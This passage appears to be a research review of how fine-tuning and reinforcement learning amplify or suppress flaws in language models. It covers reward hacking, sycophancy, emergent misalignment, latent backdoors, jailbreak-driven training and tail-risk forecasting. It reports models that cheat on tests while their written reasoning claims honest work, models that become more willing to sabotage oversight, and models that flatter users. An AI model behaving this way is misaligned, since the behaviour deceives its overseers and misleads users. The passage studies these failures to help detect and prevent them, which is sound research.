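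A reward model that can't distinguish a bias from quality can suppress the bias only by giving up some quality. Comparisons in which the better response lacks the bias would help it tell them apart, but someone must first know which bias to look for. Hahm and colleagues also tried to detect the problem by checking whether a model's responses to a prompt form two clusters with different rewards. Their detector's false-positive rate was 56%, too high for practical use.

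### Letting the model judge

Replacing human raters with the model itself adds another source of error. According to *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), language models that judge answers tend to prefer their own, sometimes even when those answers are wrong. Disguising an answer's style reduces this preference but can't eliminate it, because a model that has learned something false will also favour answers that repeat it. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that training on such judgments strengthens the preference.

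Training a model on its own grades can also produce different results from the same starting point. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B on rewards it gave its own answers. Sixty runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order but ended with different personas, including a party loyalist and a model that declared its own work worth full marks. Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, but it shows how much chance can matter when no outside standard corrects the reward.

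Majority voting is a more systematic way for a model to supply its own labels. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers a question many times, and training rewards the responses that match the most common answer. If a model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, A wins the vote in about 94% of samples of 64 responses. Training then makes A more common, even if it is wrong.

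In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) trained five instruction-tuned models this way on competition mathematics mixed with jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's refusals. The table shows the percentage of responses to held-out prompts that were harmful, for two of the prompt sets. They trained on each set separately.

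| Model | WildJailbreak: before | WildJailbreak: after | Llama Artifacts: before | Llama Artifacts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 41% | 3% | 74% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36% | 2% | 82% | 94% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6% | 1% | 18% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35% | 16% | 8% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 0% | 90% | 88% |

Safe responses became more common wherever they were already in the majority. Harmful responses were in the majority in three cases, and they became more common in one, changed little in another and disappeared in the third. Khattar and colleagues conclude that the method reinforces whichever behaviour dominates, but for harmful behaviour only one model supports this conclusion.

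The paper's explanation for the asymmetry suggests that the loop reinforces the most uniform answer, which may come from a minority of responses. The program took the last token of each response as its vote. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, while harmful answers end in many. If 48 of 64 responses comply with a request and all end differently, and the other 16 refuse and end alike, refusal wins with 16 votes because each compliant ending gets only one.

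Adding jailbreak prompts also reduced the models' gains in mathematics. Qwen2.5 1.5B improved from 24% to 38% when it trained on mathematics alone, but reached only 32% to 36% with jailbreak prompts mixed in. When ordinary instructions were mixed in instead, all five models responded harmfully more often to another set of jailbreak prompts. The rate rose from 4% to 20% in Llama 3.2 3B. Khattar and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to comply more readily in general. So even if most of a model's responses to harmful prompts are safe, training can make it less safe by rewarding compliance on other prompts.

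### Training for consistency

Consistency training encourages a model to agree with itself across samples, answer formats or rewordings of a prompt. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on models they had first fine-tuned to misbehave. To make models sycophantic, for instance, they used about 20 exchanges in which a user gave the right answer to an arithmetic problem and the assistant confirmed it. They then tested whether the models would also confirm wrong answers.

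The paper compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B built from the base model with versions built from the instruction-tuned model, averaging over five of the methods. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% in the versions built from the base model and fell by 0.2% in those built from the instruction-tuned model. Reward hacking fell in both, by 16.0% and 14.9% respectively. The paper defines these changes as percentage points, but in another of its experiments reward hacking falls by 39.0% from a starting rate of 22.8%, which is possible only if the change is relative. The size of these effects is therefore less clear than their direction.

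Africa and Mani suggest that consistency favours behaviour that is already stable. Sycophantic responses followed a rigid pattern of confirmation and praise, while attempts to cheat varied widely. Refusals have a similar advantage in a majority vote. Their explanation doesn't account for why instruction tuning protected the model from a rise in sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute that protection to RLHF, but they didn't test which part of post-training was responsible.

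Selection can't explain all of the results, because reward hacking still fell by about 7 points when the team retrained models on one of their own responses per prompt, without selection or revision. Sycophancy hardly changed in that test, but it rose by up to 8 points under several methods that selected or revised responses. Selection or revision therefore seems to cause the rise in sycophancy, while reward hacking may fall partly because a habit recently trained into the model fades as it trains on other text.

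The effect can also change direction with model size. Consistency training increased reward hacking in all ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, by 23% on average. Each combination of model and method had only one run, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a loop safe in a small model will be safe in a large one.

### Copies of copies

A model's outputs can also train its successors. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) planted traits such as sycophancy, misanthropy and superstitious optimism in Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models. In each cycle, they trained a fresh copy of the initial model on the previous generation's outputs. The traits mostly persisted or faded. When the outputs were free-form documents, a trait grew by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 trials. Models whose traits grew usually became less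 coherent, and one that became extremely optimistic ended up writing little but emojis.

This seems to conflict with a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues, described in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), that repeated self-training steadily strengthens a model's prior biases if the model learns from examples roughly as a Bayesian would. The results may be compatible, because each cycle uses a fresh copy of the initial model, whose biases could wear away a planted trait but reinforce a bias from pretraining.

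Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested such a pretrained bias by repeatedly training Qwen2.5-0.5B on biographies it had written. When the model completed biographies from real openings, a score for how unequally it recognised men's and women's occupations rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. When it instead wrote whole biographies after seeing a few examples, the score rose to 18.8 and then fell back to 13.5. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 42% to 32% with the first method and to 25%, the level of random guessing, with the second. The later bias scores may therefore reflect the model breaking down. The first round is better evidence of growing bias, because both methods raised the score by about three points while MMLU accuracy barely fell.

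Roe and colleagues found reliable growth only when they used DPO and continued training from the previous checkpoint. In each cycle, they treated the latest model's responses as preferred and the initial model's as rejected, which rewards whatever distinguishes the two. The preference data that Blank and colleagues studied in OLMo 3 increased sycophancy in the same way.

A simple calculation shows why continuing from the last checkpoint matters. Suppose planting a trait raises its rate from 1% to 2.7%, a shift of 1 in log-odds, and each cycle then adds half the current distance from the initial model. After five cycles the shift is $1.5^5$, or 7.6, and the rate is 95%. If every cycle instead restarts from the initial model and moves half as far as the previous one, the shift shrinks to 0.03 and the rate returns to about 1%. In the experiments, restarting mostly prevented growth. The exception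 combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate, which is consistent with each cycle moving the model too far for a restart to undo.

The experiment assumed that users always prefer the newest model's responses, but real users may not. Their choices can also guide repeated training well. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, describe an earlier result in which a model trained repeatedly on outputs that people select can converge on what those people prefer, which is desirable only if they don't prefer flattery. That result also assumes that the model learns only from its own outputs. Zhang and colleagues show that when two models train on each other's outputs, more human selection for one model can sometimes make it less aligned with its own users.

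### OpenAI's goblins

A loop of this kind seems to have affected ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to put goblins and other creatures into metaphors often. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", a personality users could choose for ChatGPT. During training, a reward meant to encourage Nerdy's playful style also favoured words for creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins scored higher than other outputs for the same task. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

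The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. For a rare word, equal proportional rises mean nearly equal shifts in log-odds, so training seems to have changed a habit the model has in all contexts. Some of the outputs became SFT data, which could teach the model the habit again. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other verbal tics.

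OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

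OpenAI gives stronger evidence for the role of the reward than for the role of the reused outputs. GPT-5.5 could have learned the habit from the SFT data, from the same faulty reward, or from both. A training run with the reward but without the creature examples would help separate these causes, but OpenAI reports no such run.

The case is also hard to classify as either an introduced flaw or an inherited one. Any base model trained on fantasy fiction can write about goblins, so strictly speaking, post-training amplified something that was already there. But a base model would probably almost never mention a goblin in programming advice, and if none appeared in a large sample, the working definition would count the habit as introduced.

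Whether GPT-5.5's habit counts as a pretraining error also depends on which model it is compared with. Post-training may have introduced the habit relative to GPT-5.5's own base model, while the examples that taught it came from earlier models. If a future base model learns the habit from web pages that quote ChatGPT, the same flaw will count as a pretraining error. Developers can't trace that history by comparing a model with its own base, so they also need to record which models wrote their training data.

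## Rare harmful behaviour

OpenAI could trace its models' frequent use of the word "goblin" because the word appeared often enough to be counted. A model that threatens one user in 100,000 is much harder to catch, and its developer may release it after testing finds no threats.

A rare harmful mode is a coherent kind of bad behaviour, such as threatening users or sabotaging their work, that has a small total probability. A dropped "not" that turns a warning into bad advice is an isolated mistake, not a mode. Suppose the chance that a model writes a hostile sentence is 1 in 100,000. The hostility is a mode if the next sentence is then hostile half the time, and an isolated mistake if the chance is still 1 in 100,000. The responses in a mode probably share a cause in the model's weights, so training that makes one of them more likely can make the others more likely too.

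Very different patterns of behaviour can also produce the same average rate. A rate of 1 in 100,000 could mean that every conversation carries the same tiny risk, or that one prompt in 100,000 triggers the behaviour every time. Once someone has found such a prompt, they can easily reproduce the behaviour, but a million samples from other prompts won't reveal it.

Real models show both patterns. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five post-trained open models, without tricks to get round refusals. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one response judged harmful. Some of these may be false alarms, since a judge that wrongly flags one response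 in 10,000 would flag at least one for 63% of requests. The judge is probably more accurate than that, because OLMo 3 7B gave a flagged response to only 17.9% of requests.

The wording of a request greatly affected the chance of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get round refusals. They estimated that Llama 3.1 8B had a 1 in 8 million chance of responding harmfully to the original wording of a question about spreading xenophobia, compared with 28% for the worst rewording.

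### Tests that are too small

A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 samples, yet it would occur about 10,000 times in a billion conversations. If it doesn't appear in the test, the developer can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to about 300,000 cases in a billion conversations.

Finding out whether fine-tuning amplified a rare mode takes far more samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in 100,000 at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 2.4 million responses from each model. A much smaller study would probably miss such a rise, so a report of no change is weak evidence that the rate stayed the same.

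Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, draw $k$ responses from this unsafe version $q$, and weight each harmful one by the ratio of its probabilities under the original model $p$ and the unsafe one:

$$\hat{Q}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i|x)}{q(y_i|x)}\,h(y_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. If the original model gives a response with probability 0.01% and the unsafe version gives it with probability 10%, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a case. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the method needs the model's weights, and it can easily miss a kind of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces.

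OpenAI tests new models on realistic prompts to predict how often they will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model write the next response, and counted the misbehaviour. Across 60 comparisons from three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall. The simulation beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by at least half.

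The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting a form of reward hacking that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to fix. Limited sample size is harder to overcome. The team set its detection threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that the method loses resolution as events become rarer.

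### Forecasting from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the worst queries in a small test to the worst query in a large deployment. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability $p$, which is the chance that a response shows the behaviour, and convert it to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. They then assume that the share of queries above a high score, $S(\psi)$, falls exponentially. This is one of three shapes that extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs, allows for such a tail. With $a$ negative,

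$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad \psi_n \approx -\frac{\ln n + b}{a},$$

where $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ should exceed. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor, where $p$ is the elicitation probability of the worst query. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. This tenfold step lowers $-\ln p$ by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more steps, to 100,000 queries, lower it to 6.1 and then 4.1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. The worst query in a deployment of 100,000 should therefore produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although the developer may never have seen it happen.

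Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models and their base versions, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information that another model had generated. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

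Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other ways of conveying the same information. In a smaller test that counted sampled responses containing a key word, the predictions were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with ordinary system prompts instead of adversarial requests, predicting the highest probability of a misaligned answer to within 5 percentage points on average.

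These forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the test contains, and they extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond it. The models in *Conditional misalignment* misbehaved only when the prompt resembled their bad training examples, so this method would miss their misbehaviour unless some test queries contained similar cues. A developer could still run the same forecast on a base model and its post-trained version to learn whether the tail had grown or shrunk, without collecting millions of responses.

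### Why reweighting never reaches zero

The reweighting formula for RLHF can make a harmful response rarer but can't make it impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave an early argument that this leaves every such model open to misuse. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

$$P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha)P_{+},$$

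where $P_{-}$ is a badly behaved component, $P_{+}$ a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ the weight of the bad component before the model sees a prompt. The components might correspond to different sources of training text, such as toxic forums and polite ones. Alignment reduces $\alpha$, but the context can change the weights again. Wolf and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is above zero and the two components are different enough, some prompt will make the model behave almost like $P_{-}$, however small $\alpha$ is.

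Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, make a related argument about whole systems. They call alignment support-preserving if every output that was possible before alignment remains possible afterwards. A filter could block the remaining harmful outputs, but filters must work quickly and may miss harm that takes longer reasoning to recognise. In their experiments, giving filters more computation reduced the rate of harmful outputs, but the rate levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter. They judged harm by keywords, so part of the remaining rate could come from responses that named an attack to warn against it.

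The premise that alignment preserves support is true of almost any language model, because every token has a nonzero probability. Even an untrained network could in principle write any threat, so a nonzero probability of a harmful behaviour isn't evidence that a model learned it in pretraining or that post-training failed to correct it.

In the ideal formula for fine-tuning with a KL penalty, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are multiplied by β = 10, training can divide the odds of a response by at most about 22,000. A harmful behaviour that starts at 1 in 1,000 then falls no lower than about 1 in 22 million, or 45 cases in a billion conversations. Real training changes weights that all prompts share, rather than just reweighting a fixed list of responses, and without a KL penalty the objective sets no lower limit on the probability. But training also makes slower progress as the behaviour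 gets rarer.

Many deployed systems discard the least likely tokens before choosing one, which gives any response that needs a discarded token a probability of zero. This prevents many random slips but offers little protection against a harmful mode of behaviour. In a context where a hostile reply is the natural continuation, every token in that reply may be likely enough to keep.

Wolf and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the bad component of the mixture keeps behaving differently from the good one as a text gets longer, which is roughly what makes it a mode. The theorem needs this assumption because any distribution can be split into a better part and a worse part, so the split alone proves nothing. Measurements on Meta's LLaMA models gave some support for the assumption. They also gave a preliminary sign that RLHF makes the bad component more distinct. If so, RLHF could make a behaviour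 rarer on average but easier to provoke.

### When a tiny probability matters

A tiny chance of a harmful response may matter little on its own, but rewording the question can make it much larger. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had about a 5 in a trillion chance of responding harmfully to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. If a billion people each asked it once a day, there would be one harmful response about every 200 days. One rewording raised the chance to 1.5 in 1,000. An estimate as low as 5 in a trillion is very uncertain, but even if it were off by a factor of a thousand, most of the danger would come from the rewording.

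A zero probability of harmful behaviour is a poor standard for alignment. Developers should ask how likely the behaviour is in the worst contexts that users will plausibly create, and how bad a single case would be. A rate of one in a million conversations is tolerable for rude replies but may not be for help with a mass-casualty weapon.

Low rates of harmful behaviour can also rise again during later training. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen dormant harmful behaviour that someone planted earlier.

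### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can make a rare mode common even when the training data contains no examples of most of the resulting behaviour. One case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that misaligned answers made up 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

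Training on bad advice can cause broad misalignment, as training on insecure code can. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set caused broad misalignment, while good advice on the same questions did not. For instance, after training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

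Wang and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on bad advice misaligned it about as much as the ordinary version, so the misalignment can't come only from losing safety training. When they used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, a version of o3-mini without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary one. They suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model trains on its own responses, as in the experiments on starting probability described earlier.

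Researchers have since reproduced the effect in many open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models gave misaligned answers to the eight original questions 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice.

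Models differed widely in the largest comparison so far, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). The team trained eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on subjects outside the training data. Their score is the rise in misbehaviour after fine-tuning divided by the largest rise possible, so a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. Averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, with Gemma 4 31B at 0.079, and showed no clear relation to model size. Ministral also lost nearly 7 points on tests of ability, which may explain part of its score. Qwen's near-zero score may be due to the training method, which left much of its unusual architecture unchanged.

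They also found that the usual test can miss real changes. On average across the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight original questions but raised the discrimination score by 0.18. A developer who relied on those questions would have concluded that the training was safe.

### Misalignment from reward hacking

Reinforcement learning can accidentally teach a model to cheat. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to exploit faults in its real training environments then misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained OLMo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on programming problems whose tests were easy to cheat. Some models learned about the cheats from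 the prompt, and others from about 70,000 synthetic documents added to their training.

Most models learned to cheat when the prompt described the methods, while only the OLMo models did so from the documents alone. The misalignment that followed was real but uneven. The table shows the OLMo models trained on the documents, with two runs for each size:

| Run | Average of six tests | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption | Original study's questions |
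|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, first | 12.8% | 65% | 4% | 2.5% |
| 7B, second | 10.0% | 39% | 10% | 3.5% |
| 32B, first | 6.3% | 25% | 9% | 2.1% |
| 32B, second | 5.7% | 15% | 15% | 2.7% |

Much of the average comes from one test, Frame Colleague. Two comparisons also make the cause less certain. The 7B model became slightly more misaligned even when it trained in the same environment with no way to cheat. The documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not observed this in its own models.

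Models trained with the KL penalty still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, and they showed less misalignment elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues speculate that these models had memorised the cheat without reasoning about it.

Wang and colleagues found a similarly limited effect in a reasoning model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks. It became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Reward hacking can spread into other misconduct, but evidence from outside Anthropic points to a weaker and less consistent effect than that of training on bad advice.

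### Personas from pretraining

Nadaf describes two explanations for why training on a narrow task changes behaviour elsewhere. Bad answers may be evidence about the kind of character who would write them, so training strengthens a character the model can already produce, and the model then answers every question as that character. Alternatively, the changes that serve the narrow task may happen to affect unrelated behaviour. The first explanation fits the persona view of Marks and colleagues, and it would make emergent misalignment a clear case of fine-tuning amplifying something from pretraining.

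Wang and colleagues looked for a villainous character inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features, on the model's activity as it processed pretraining text. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Their reinforcement learning result is further evidence that the model already had such a character, because a reward is only a number and carries too little information to describe one.

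Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated similar features and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning models on these human-written documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content produced clear changes.

The question-and-answer format of the training data may cause broad misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and so, to a lesser degree, did the most upvoted ones. The second result is hard to explain with the persona account, since good chemistry answers don't suggest a villain. Some of the effect may come from fine-tuning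 weakening the models' safety training.

In the strongest causal test, Nadaf measured how Qwen2.5 14B's internal activity differed when it read the same responses after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless or as cautious. The differences shared a component across four unrelated fields. Removing that component from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. Adding the shared component to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

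The structure therefore existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but Nadaf started from a post-trained model, so it may not come from pretraining. Removing it also prevented the model from learning the bad advice itself. That may be why the intervention worked, in which case the result is weaker evidence about why learning bad advice affects other behaviour. When Nadaf trained on code, he could not reproduce the original finding's contrast between insecure code and the same code framed as educational. Models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version.

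Comparisons with base models suggest that misaligned models inherit their behaviour only modestly. Zhang and colleagues scored base models and the misaligned models fine-tuned from them on the same questions, and found a correlation of about 0.3. By that measure, the base models' scores account for only about 9% of the variance in scores from question to question after fine-tuning.

Recovery is also less certain than early results implied. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model with about 200 harmless examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a model recover even faster, after 40 examples of good financial advice, and then become hard to misalign again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the team matched their lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the recovered model again.

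The evidence favours the view that a shared direction for bad character exists before the harmful fine-tuning, and that narrow training can strengthen it. Pretraining is the most plausible source of this direction, but all the experiments above start from models that were already trained. Testing this directly requires changing the pretraining text, which researchers have begun to do with text about misaligned AI.

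## Whether a corrected error is removed or only suppressed

Training has removed a flaw if the network no longer represents it, and has only suppressed it if the network still represents it but rarely acts on it. For example, a model that stops insulting people after post-training may have lost the ability to write insults, or may just rarely use it. The reweighting formula doesn't distinguish the two cases because it describes only output probabilities, which could be the same in both. The difference matters when someone trains the model further, since a suppressed flaw may come back.

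Removal is not always the right goal. A false belief about a date could be removed from the weights without harming the model. But a model needs some representation of insults to recognise one, moderate a forum or write a convincing villain. For a tendency such as hostility, a good correction would leave the knowledge in place and make the behaviour reliably rare.

### Telling removal from suppression

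Researchers can look for a flaw inside the network with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity. If the probe works, the information is present, though it may not affect the network's output. If the probe fails, the network may still contain the information in a form that the probe can't read. Changing the internal activity and observing the effect on the output gives better evidence of what the network uses.

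Behaviour in unfamiliar contexts can also show that an error was only suppressed. If a model is polite in English but hostile in a language that post-training neglected, training has not removed the hostility. The covert dialect bias that survived training against overt racism is a similar case. A model that behaves well in every context tested may still fail in another.

A third test is how quickly the flaw returns during later training. Speed alone is weak evidence, because almost any model can learn bad behaviour from bad examples. A quick return suggests suppression if a similar model that never had the flaw learns it more slowly, or if the flaw returns during training on text that contains no examples of it. Researchers rarely make the comparison between models because it requires pretraining a second one.

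### How DPO reduces toxic output

In each layer of a transformer, a block called the MLP adds a weighted sum of vectors to the network's running state:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i(x)\,v_i.$$

Each term is the contribution of one neuron. The vector $v_i$ is part of the model's weights, so it is the same for every input, while the activation $m_i$ depends on the input $x$. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* that some of these vectors in GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters, made swear words and insults more likely.

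They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless text. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic vectors hardly changed, but small changes throughout the network shifted its running state so that the vectors' activations dropped. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the capability without removing it. They could restore the toxic output by reactivating the vectors.

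The unchanged toxic vectors are weaker evidence of suppression than the reactivation, which shows that the vectors still worked. Every set of weights that Lee and colleagues compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means the same direction, so DPO preserved the toxic vectors no better than the rest of the model. A short training run that taught the model something new would probably leave its weights just as similar.

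Later work revised the account of how the bypass works. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, copied the toxic neurons' activations from DPO-trained models into the original models. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 Medium. The highest figure was for GPT-2 Medium, the model used in the original study.

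DPO slightly changed activations across all the MLP neurons. Between 52% and 58% of neurons pushed the model's state less towards toxicity than before, and the rest pushed it more, leaving a net reduction. When Yang and colleagues copied only the helpful changes, they got 85% to 121% of DPO's effect, though leaving out the changes that worked in the opposite direction made a high figure likely. The toxic vectors survived in these models too, so the newer account still describes suppression. Both studies used DPO on one narrow dataset, so they don't show what a long, varied post-training run does.

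### Returning to pretraining behaviour

If post-training mostly suppresses flaws, further training might bring them back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call a model's tendency to return to its pretraining behaviour elasticity. Because a model that predicts text well can also compress it, they treat training as compressing several datasets at once. They prove that when a small new dataset is added, the fit to each existing dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining corpus is 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the corpus, up to a constant factor.

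In the proof, the model learns all the datasets together, so their order has no effect. In practice, a model learns them one after another, and the most recent data often has an influence far out of proportion to its size. The theorem is therefore more useful as an analogy than as a prediction of how a fine-tuned model will behave.

Ji and colleagues saved three successive checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning and trained each on responses written by another. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's responses gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. They infer that returning a model to an earlier state is easier than moving it to a later one. But some of the differences were tiny, and the earlier checkpoints may have written more predictable text, which would also lower the loss.

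They also trained models towards safe or positive responses and then, with less data, towards the opposite. Models with more training in the first round lost the safe or positive behaviour faster at first, and the decline then slowed. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. But a model that starts with a higher score has further to fall, and the second round taught the opposite behaviour directly, so the models may have been learning from the new data with no particular pull towards pretraining.

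Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, separate these two influences. Their theory is simplest for a response of one token, when training on a token directly changes only the scores for that same prompt. Let $s$ be the probability of an aligned response, $a$ the distribution of tokens among aligned responses, $b$ the distribution among the others, and $p$ the distribution in the training data. A small SFT step of size η changes $s$ by about

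$$\Delta s \approx \eta\, s(1-s)\Big[(a-b)\cdot p \;+\; (1-s)\|b\|^2 - s\|a\|^2\Big].$$

The term with $p$ is the driving force, which depends on the training data. The other two terms are the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current distribution. It arises because SFT raises the probability of the training text by lowering the probability of the model's existing responses. The quantity $\|a\|^2$, the sum of the squared probabilities, is 1 if all aligned responses are the same token and 0.1 if they are spread evenly over ten tokens.

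Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, and its other responses are spread evenly over ten tokens. Further training on unrelated text provides no driving force. If the model has only one way of refusing, the rebound force is −0.89. If it has ten equally likely ways, the force is −0.08, about eleven times weaker, so varied refusals should last longer.

In this simple case, the rebound force pulls the model towards a balance that depends on how concentrated the two groups of responses are, not towards its pretraining behaviour. Pretraining can still matter in the full theory, because it affects how training on one text changes the response to another. But the formula is better at explaining why a correction weakens than why the decline would stop at the base model's rate.

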